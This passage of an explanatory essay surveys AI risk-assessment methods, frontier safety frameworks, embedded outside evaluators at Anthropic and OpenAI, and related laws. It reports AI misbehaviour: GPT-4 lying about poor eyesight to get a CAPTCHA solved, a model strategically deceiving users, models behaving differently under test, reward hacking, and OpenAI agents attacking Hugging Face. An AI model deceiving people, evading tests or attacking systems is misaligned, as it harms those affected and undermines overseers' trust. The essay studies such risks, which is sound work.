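The analysts take a baseline from past attacks. Experts then estimate how much a model with a given test score would raise each of four factors. They give ranges rather than single numbers, so a computer draws values from the ranges many times to show how widely the results vary. Expected damage is the product of the four factors, so if AI raised each by half, the damage would be about five times as high.

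A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Its main advantage is that it can represent a shared cause directly. In the example of the two safeguards, suppose that 1 per cent of dangerous requests use a new trick, which beats each safeguard 70 per cent of the time. The remaining requests beat each safeguard about 0.3 per cent of the time. Each safeguard still fails about 1 time in 100 overall:

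0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.003 ≈ 0.01

Once the model has failed, the chance that the request used the trick rises from 1 per cent to about 70 per cent, so the filter also fails about 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, of the time. The network shows that the trick links the two failures, which is a reason for the company to work on the trick rather than add another similar filter.

In a Bayesian network, an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them. The arrows from causes to effects also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show attackers and defenders adapting to each other. Most scenario models have trouble with this too, because they describe one attack against one fixed defence.

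Which method is better depends on the decision. Scenarios are good for finding the step of an attack that is easiest to block, but they cover only the attacks somebody thought of, so many participants saw the scenarios' totals as lower bounds. A network is suited to judging whether a risk has crossed a limit that should trigger a pause or an audit, but a cautious limit needs an upper bound, which is harder to justify.

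The participants mostly expected to need several models. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but still rank the same precaution higher, and that can be enough to act on. The matching rankings are weaker evidence if both models are based on the same experts or test scores, because they may share the same errors, just as two similar filters may miss the same things.

Expert judgement is the weak point of both methods, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check it against. Few people know enough about both AI and, say, biological weapons. Good general forecasters may help, though the participants were unsure whether such forecasters could judge highly technical steps. Some researchers have tried using language models in place of experts. This is cheap, and the answers can be close to those of human experts, but any biases from the model's training can then affect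 the estimate of how dangerous AI is.

The best defence of these models is that people can test parts of them. A trial can measure how much better novice hackers do with an AI model's help, and analysts can use the result to correct one number in a larger calculation. They can also vary each guess to see which ones would change the conclusion if they were wrong.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

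Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the more basic objection that many accidents in complex systems happen although every part works as specified. In 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software treated the jolt of its unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Because the sensors detected a real jolt and the software executed its instructions, a fault tree that lists only broken parts would not include this accident.

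Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this view to AI. A model's score on a safety test is a property of one component, they argue, while safety depends on how the model, its users, the company and its incentives fit together. (They reject the study of risk from hypothetical future AI, so they would not welcome every use of Leveson's methods in this field.)

Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. A regulator gives rules to a company, managers give instructions to engineers, and engineers or software control a machine. Each acts on a model of what is happening at the level below, based on feedback from that level. Accidents happen when these controls are missing or unsuitable, often because one of the models is wrong.

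STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the matching method of hazard analysis. It has four steps:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw who or what controls what, including the reports that flow back.
3. For each control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to take it at all, to take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
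4. They look for reasons why that might happen.

Suppose a safety team at an AI company can halt a model's release. The team might fail to halt it, halt it after outsiders already have a copy, or lift the halt too soon. It might make any of these mistakes because its test results come from a version that engineers have since changed, or because managers reward people for releasing on time, and better scores for the model would fix neither problem.

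Leveson's distrust of probabilities owes a lot to cases like the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. She investigated the accidents with Clark Turner. The manufacturer's fault tree had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, with no apparent justification. It is easy to invent such numbers for software or management, and multiplying a few of them makes almost anything look safe. Kroll and colleagues note that overconfidence in the Therac-25's design led people to discount reports of real incidents. STPA requires a control for a serious hazard even if someone thinks it is unlikely.

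Defenders of PRA reply that Leveson's objection is an argument against bad PRA. Good assessments now include shared causes and human error, and even the 1975 study gave useful warning of the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. A company that has found 200 hazards and can fix only 20 this year has to rank them. If it refuses to write down probabilities, it will still use some, but nobody will be able to check them. Leveson's objection is strongest where there is no failure record, as with the worst risks from AI. But STPA gives little help in deciding how much safety is enough.

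STPA is also hard to apply to AI. The model may control other things, such as a company's computers, and nobody can fully inspect how it represents the world. If someone gives it an email account, it can also influence people through a route missing from the analysts' diagram. The method does not depend on numerical guesses, but analysts still have to imagine the failures. In STPA's defence, most of the other controllers are people and institutions, which are easier to examine, and analysts can begin before the system exists.

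### Making the case for safety

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms produce safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to show that the platform is safe, rather than an inspector having to show that it is dangerous.

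An AI company might argue that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, because it fails at easier tasks. If the model can help, the company might argue that its monitoring would catch the attempt in time. Estimates from PRA can serve as evidence for such claims, so the two methods can be used together.

The first of these arguments has a gap, because testers who fail to get a dangerous answer out of a model may just not have found the right way to ask. A later user may also give the model better tools.

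A safety case also becomes less reliable as it depends on more claims. If it needs ten independent claims to be true, and each is 95 per cent likely, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The people who write a safety case want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people involved in the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. He preferred the name "risk case", to remind people to look for what could go wrong.

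Supporters of safety cases answer that a written argument at least gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. A company can also tie each claim to a measurement and review the argument when the measurement changes, which helps with systems that change after release.

The words "for a stated use" are harder to deal with. Wisakanto and colleagues worry that assessors will describe a convenient, narrow use and leave out the dangerous ones. Khlaaf wants developers to define the conditions under which a system should work, as makers of driverless cars do for roads and weather, because a model with no such limits has too many possible uses for anyone to assess. The two positions are compatible only if the company prevents uses outside the limits. For example, a safety case that covers only questions about cooking is worth very little if the system will also answer questions about nerve gas.

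## What has reached practice at AI companies and in law?

AI companies have so far adopted simpler tools than fault trees and Bayesian networks. They test models for dangerous abilities, publish rules for acting on the results and, since the autumn of 2026, let a few outsiders check the work from inside the companies. These practices took about ten years to go from research idea to company routine, and legislators have begun to make some of them compulsory.

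### Early research agendas

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the research priorities document that accompanied the open letter of January 2015. They sorted near-term work by what could go wrong: the system may not meet its specification, the specification may be wrong, an attacker may break in, or people may be unable to correct the system once it is running. The document guided the choice of grants that Musk funded that year, and more technical agendas then replaced it.

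*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) became the best known of these. It uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (a negative side effect), or cover up a mess because it is rewarded when it can't see any (reward hacking). The other three problems are how to supervise work that people can't fully check, let a system experiment without doing damage, and keep it reliable in surroundings unlike those where it learned. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces today's work on alignment, interpretability and the control of misbehaving models back to this list. OpenAI now tests its own models for reward hacking.

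Four of the paper's six authors later founded organisations that shaped today's outside checks on AI companies. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and Jacob Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that is checking OpenAI's safety tests.

The research agenda closest to Tallinn was *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), or ARCHES, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. Critch had founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the charity that made grants from Tallinn's donations. ARCHES lists 29 research directions. Critch and Krueger argued that aligning one system with one person isn't enough, since many systems that each serve their own users well could still cause a catastrophe together. Little of this has reached practice, because companies still mostly assess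 their own models one at a time.

Academic research on safety is growing but is still a small part of the field. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classed 2,874, or 2.8 per cent, as purely about safety. They left out preprints and two of the largest conferences of 2025, so they missed some of the work. A few small teams of evaluators probably changed company routines more than most of those papers did.

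### How METR got inside the companies

Christiano started the Alignment Research Center in 2021. Open Philanthropy, using Moskovitz and Tuna's money, gave it $265,000 in March 2022. After the FTX exchange collapsed, the centre said it would return the $1.25 million it had received from the FTX Foundation. Both grants were for the centre rather than its evaluation team, so they don't show how much founders paid for the tests.

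The team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. In one trial, with help from the researchers, the model claimed to have poor eyesight to get a hired worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The team became a separate non-profit, METR, in December 2023. METR says it received support in 2024 from the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Tallinn's 2025 grant round also included METR.

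Apollo Research, founded in 2023 to study AI systems that deceive their developers, also had early support from Open Philanthropy. Apollo Research (2024) describes a demonstration it prepared for the British summit at Bletchley Park, in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived its users. The link between a founder and an evaluator is clearest at Redwood Research. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood also investigated a serious incident at OpenAI.

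For the first few years, evaluators usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. The developer was involved in 12 of them. The other three were METR's evaluations of Chinese models.

Such tests come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that much of the danger depends on the company's monitoring and habits. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

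For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read those models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access". Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

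### What the evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups, including Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table gives the main terms.

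| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company computers, desks and internal tools, about the same as Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can't block a report but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
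| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts | OpenAI can ask for redactions; nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

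Apollo's project is the closest of these to a safety case. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer. Apollo will examine four such claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that hard tests do not provoke such behaviour, that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Outsiders can challenge each claim separately, which is much of what supporters of safety cases hoped for.

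On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but the study explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would increase the danger METR was studying, but the redactions also leave readers unable to check the conclusions. Anthropic could redact anything in this study that was not public, whereas three weeks earlier it had announced only narrow categories of redaction for the embedded team.

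OpenAI's terms are stricter in some ways. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, although Transluce can report what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems to conflict with the main reason for putting evaluators inside a company, which was to find dangers that appear before release.

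Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI had accepted them voluntarily, but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

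A deeper objection concerns METR's independence, and *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic likened its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it chooses. METR refuses payment for its assessments but accepts free use of the models. Tallinn has funded METR and also owns a large stake in Anthropic. Nothing suggests that he has tried to influence METR's findings, but an ordinary auditor would have to take such a tie seriously.

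METR's record is better than these ties might suggest. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In October it reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses. Both companies gave METR access and got criticism they could use. It is less clear what would happen if METR found something that ought to stop a profitable release.

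Founders may soon provide only a small share of the funding for this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, compared with METR's $71 million. It also acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

### Rules for dangerous capabilities

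An evaluator's findings matter more if the company has said in advance what it will do about them. A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR's team proposed the basic elements in September 2023, under the name "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic published the first such policy the same month. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to write their own frameworks.

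The frameworks differ in detail but generally work like this:

1. The company names a capability threshold, such as a model that could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models for that capability during development and before release. Some companies add an easier early warning threshold, so that they have time to prepare.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule it out, the company adds safeguards. These may include filters, closer monitoring and better protection against theft of the model.
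4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company delays the release or, under the strictest rules, stops training.

The last step is the most exposed to competition. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Anthropic originally promised in its policy not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready, but TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped that promise. A company that stops alone may lose its customers without making the world much safer, since its rivals carry on. This is the public-good problem again, and companies can't solve it with frameworks they each write for themselves.

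Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how a threshold judgement works in practice. One of its thresholds concerns models automating AI research, the first step in the cycle of self-improvement that persuaded Tallinn in 2009. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document, notes that the company still rated this risk "low", but with less confidence than before. Models now did so well on its best tests that it could no longer learn much from the scores.

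METR read a private version of the report along with other confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then. The two organisations disagreed about the threshold despite having much the same evidence.

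In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or otherwise get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, though he would prefer that they honour it. He also expects them to act on an obviously dangerous model that has technically crossed no threshold. If he is right, thresholds mainly determine when a company's managers have to think hard. That has some value, but it gives outsiders much less to rely on than a fixed limit would.

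### What the law requires

Four sets of rules cover the largest developers or soon will. The details for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rules | In force | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | August 2025 | Assess systemic risks; those who sign the code must model and estimate them |
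| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The European code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The New York law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million. The publicity from a violation matters more than the fine to a company that raised $81.3 billion in one share sale.

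California made the largest change to the status of the frameworks by requiring companies there to follow the ones they publish. The state can fine a company that breaks its own rules. A small non-profit's 2023 proposal has therefore become, in a basic form, a legal duty. But companies still write the rules, and every specific promise now carries some legal risk, so their lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague.

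None of these laws requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. The largest gap is still the lack of an inspector who can stop a release, as there is in aviation. The Illinois audits will come closest to giving outsiders a right to inspect companies, which will have to undergo them even if they dislike their auditor's earlier findings.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

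The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades companies from A to F. Its staff collect evidence on several dozen indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for existential safety, and the institute averages the results. In survey answers published with the July 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the groups that had tested its o3 model before release.

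In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers) got a D or D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety. The panel thought the companies were racing to build systems smarter than people without a credible plan for controlling them.

These grades are more useful for comparing companies than for judging how safe any of them is. A C+ does not correspond to any probability of disaster, and because each overall grade is an average, good whistleblower rules can make up for a weak plan to keep control of a superintelligent system. A company that fills in the survey and publishes long reports will also look better than an equally careful one that does neither, although secrecy is a reasonable ground for a lower mark in this field.

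The institute chooses the indicators and the panel, and it also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which low grades help. Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, owns part of the top-ranked company, which could raise suspicion of bias in that company's favour. The experts set the grades themselves, and the institute publishes much of the evidence, so sceptics can review it and grade the companies again.

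### Required assessments without an agreed method

Signatories to the European code have to use "state of the art" methods to model risk, but the code does not define the phrase. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what the state of the art is. They also note that SB 53 and the Seoul commitments leave the details of risk assessment mostly open.

Those details can greatly affect a risk estimate. In the earlier example of two safeguards, the estimate depended mainly on whether their failures were linked. One company could assume linked failures and another independent ones, and both could say they had modelled the risk. A regulator comparing the two estimates would learn more about the companies' assumptions than about their models.

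Some standards for independent evaluation are starting to appear. Transluce will describe its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions independent evaluators should have. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* explains that AEF-1 also requires evaluators to have a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. The standard helps readers judge whether an evaluator was free to do the job, but it doesn't cover how to turn a test score into an estimate of risk.

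Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company did not write. The first auditors in Illinois will have no equivalent rules for catastrophic risk unless some are agreed on by 2028. Without them, the auditors will be able to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and kept the safeguards it described, but they will have little basis for judging whether these were good enough.

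## Is existential risk an engineering problem?

Tests, audits and safety cases for AI all assume that careful design and checking can lower an existential risk, much as they lower the risk of a plane crash. A danger is an engineering problem, in this sense, when the people who build and run a technology can reduce the harm by changing its design, its safeguards or the way they operate it. The argument that existential risk is a problem of this kind has four premises:

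1. People design the things that create the hazard.
2. Design methods have made other dangerous technologies safer.
3. Those methods carry over to the new hazards well enough to lower the risk.
4. Work can begin before anyone agrees how likely disaster is.

The conclusion is modest. Even if all four premises are true, engineering may lower the risk without lowering it enough.

### Rivals and criminals

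Existential risk is partly an engineering problem, because people design AI models, nuclear weapons and altered viruses. But a manager can still skip a well-designed safeguard because a rival is about to release a product.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that races between companies to cut corners on safety are an old problem with a known remedy. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and early aviation companies all cut corners because much of the harm fell on other people. Regulators ended these races with inspections, standards and liability, which made the companies bear the consequences themselves. Among makers of driverless cars, Waymo has been the most cautious and is also the most successful. Cruise fell behind after it lost its licence, and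 Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

Liability works only if somebody can trace the harm to a company and make it pay. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this has worked badly for social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products caused. Liability would be useless after an extinction because nobody would be left to sue, so a regulator would have to act on tests and near misses instead.

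Rivalry between states is harder to deal with because no regulator stands above them. The essay notes that states raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race to build unsafe nuclear power stations, because an accident mostly harms the country that allowed it. RAND (2026) similarly notes that accidents and misuse reduce the value of AI to a country. These are good reasons for a government to want safe AI in its own hospitals and banks. They don't apply to military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their essay, or to a loss of control over AI, which could harm every other country as much as the one responsible.

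Misuse is different again, because the product may be working as its designers intended. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is meant to advertise a product or steal a password, because the rest of the plan is in software that the model can't access. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers can't reliably prevent misuse inside the model. They would rely mainly on email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. This is still engineering, but much of it is a job for hospitals, banks and software firms rather than AI companies.

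Better alignment can help criminals, because a technique that makes an AI system do what its user wants also works when the user is a terrorist. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the "bad principal problem" and proposes that governments keep such people from getting very capable systems.

### What made flying safe

Between 1968 and 1977, about one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings. Between 2018 and 2022, the figure was about one in 13.7 million, according to calculations by the MIT researcher Arnold Barnett and a co-author. By that measure, flying became nearly 40 times safer.

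The aviation industry learned much of this from crashes. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air. British investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked from fatigue, and designers designed later aircraft differently. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created a federal agency to control the airspace. The regulator is still essential. After it left much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX to its manufacturer, Boeing, two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

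AI has no regulator like aviation's, and after an extinction no one would be left to investigate the failure or improve the design. Aviation's record shows that design methods work when people can survive the failures and someone can enforce the lessons.

Engineers can answer that they learn from failures much smaller than the one they fear. The attack on Hugging Face did less harm than an air crash, and it led Anthropic and OpenAI to let outside evaluators in.

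But small failures are useful warnings only if they come first and resemble the large one. A model that behaved well until it had enough power to resist correction would provide no such warning. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses the financial crisis to illustrate another way to miss the warnings. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. As long as the system could absorb shocks, a bank that ran short borrowed from another, so no failure prompted stricter rules until the whole system was fragile. Institutions that come to depend on AI could weaken just as gradually.

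Central banks use stress tests to estimate what a sudden shock would do to a bank. Vredenburgh wants similar tests for societies that rely on AI, though researchers still have to develop them. A good test would partly make up for the lack of past accidents to learn from.

### Reliable is not the same as safe

In January 2025, 96 experts published the first full International AI Safety Report, which covered the risks of general-purpose AI and the technical ways to reduce them. It found that the best available methods still had serious limitations and came with no quantitative guarantees. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025), who works on system safety at Delft University of Technology, argues that the report defined an AI system too narrowly. Its definition included one or more models plus parts such as the interface and the content filters, but left out the user and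 the organisation. That makes it easy to overlook some useful precautions, such as training the operators or banning a particular use.

Dobbe's main complaint is that the field confuses safety with reliability. A government that persecutes a minority can do great harm with a highly accurate face recognition system. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet pilots fly safely with them because they get fresh measurements on the way and have trained for sudden storms. Making a model more reliable therefore does not guarantee that anyone is safer, and an unreliable model can be safe if the people and equipment around it can cope with its mistakes.

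General-purpose models make this especially difficult. Leveson, the engineer behind STAMP and STPA, calls part of the problem the "curse of flexibility". Software lacks the physical limits of steel, so people keep adding to it until nobody understands what it should do, or even what it should not do. When a company builds a product on another company's model, the programmers are also further from the people who know how the product will affect a hospital ward or a courtroom. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that simpler systems will often be better where lives are at stake.

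This is an argument for more engineering, of a broader kind, and a hospital could act on it immediately. It is less useful against the danger that worries Tallinn, because the frontier AI companies are building general-purpose models regardless of what a hospital decides, and a model might cause harm before it reaches any customer.

AI safety researchers can still use Dobbe's approach if they treat the company itself as the system. Its models, computers, staff, managers and monitoring all operate in a definite setting that analysts can examine. The evaluators who started work inside Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 are examining parts of such a system, although neither company has given them access to all of it.

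### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary engineering carries over to AI quite well, but they reject the founders' picture of the hazard. They see AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, whose largest effects will take decades to arrive. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them, which took nearly 40 years. Hospitals also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. One widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in the developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the doctor usually suspected the infection.

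The essay distinguishes what an AI system can do from how much power it has. Many alignment researchers expect very capable systems to gain power whatever people do, so they try to give those systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and access to only the files and tools a task needs. These methods all come from established fields such as system safety and computer security.

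Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would ever give a dangerous system an important job. In one thought experiment, much like Bostrom's about the mathematical problem, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor instead imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A system might pretend to behave until it had more power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can deal with by testing and monitoring the model and examining its internal workings.

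The essay came out in 2025, and some of its forecasts now have evidence for or against them.

The economy has mostly behaved as they expected. Derek Thompson, a journalist who disagrees with them about safety, agreed in 2026 that the United States still had average growth and unemployment below 5 per cent, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI.

Their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events is close to failing. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, but did not find them clearly better. The difference between superforecasters and the entry from one company, Cassi AI, could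 easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, disputes how much this result means. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human scores date from 2024 and that AI does best where data are plentiful. Its *Not So Fast* adds that some of the questions about real-world events are really about statistics, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. The firm has an obvious interest in the answer, but a football question is poor evidence of how well AI can forecast a coup or a war. The prediction therefore still holds for now, but with no margin left on ForecastBench's questions.

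The attack on Hugging Face is more damaging to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They expected the risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but Apollo Research traced this attack to development. The agents did not first have to prove themselves in less important jobs. But the attack was not a catastrophe, and detecting and responding to such behaviour is the sort of work that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

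It is hard to say what would refute the "AI as normal technology" position as a whole. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* advises readers not to adopt the position just because one model, GPT-5, was disappointing. By the same reasoning, one impressive model would not be enough to refute it.

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can use AI without first reorganising a company. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and recover from them. For years anyone has been able to download tools that find software flaws faster than people can, and defenders have benefited because they have better access to their own systems. Narayanan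 and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk during the transition to AI.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether society could recover from the worst case. Resilience suits a global catastrophic risk, and many of the same measures would help against a misaligned AI in its early stages. But society cannot recover from extinction, so the case for relying on resilience depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement that an AI system is very unlikely to cause it.

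### What the engineering conception leaves out

Some researchers define AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call this the Engineering Conception. On this view, a project belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies the characteristic methods of safety engineers, such as finding hazards, estimating their likelihood and managing the risk.

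That definition covers tests of whether a model withstands hostile inputs, and studies of systems that learn the wrong goal. It leaves out philosophical work on what AI systems should value, theoretical arguments that a system with almost any goal would have reason to seek power, and proposals to license models by how much computing power their training uses. It would also exclude the argument about self-improving machines that brought Tallinn into the field in 2009.

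The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer a broader definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They fear that a narrow one would keep useful experts out of political discussions and let companies look responsible while ignoring everything outside engineering. They also reject a definition limited to catastrophes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to different fields.

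How much the Engineering Conception excludes depends on how broadly one defines engineering. Leveson's version includes managers, regulators and the law, so it would cover a licensing system but not purely philosophical work. Researchers who follow this broad definition would rank projects by how much harm they prevent, but the definition gives them no way to compare a small chance of extinction with a certain but smaller harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank higher, but they don't offer a calculation.

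Published AI safety research looks a lot like ordinary safety engineering. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, which they found by searching two large databases and following references from 11 influential papers, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can cause a model to make classification errors. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as a system tampering with its own reward, and only some of those papers discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see close parallels with aviation and nuclear power, where engineers also try to make equipment work predictably under unusual conditions.

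The result partly reflects the search method. The search terms included "robust", which brings in a lot of work on noisy data. The review left out most papers without peer review and all posts on online forums, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place, and the search ended in November 2023. The review is good evidence that AI safety is wider than existential risk, but it can't show that methods for handling noisy data would help to control a system more capable than its operators.

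(Part of the funding for the review came from Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Money from the technology industry supports the broader view of AI safety as well as the focus on extinction.)

### Starting before anyone agrees

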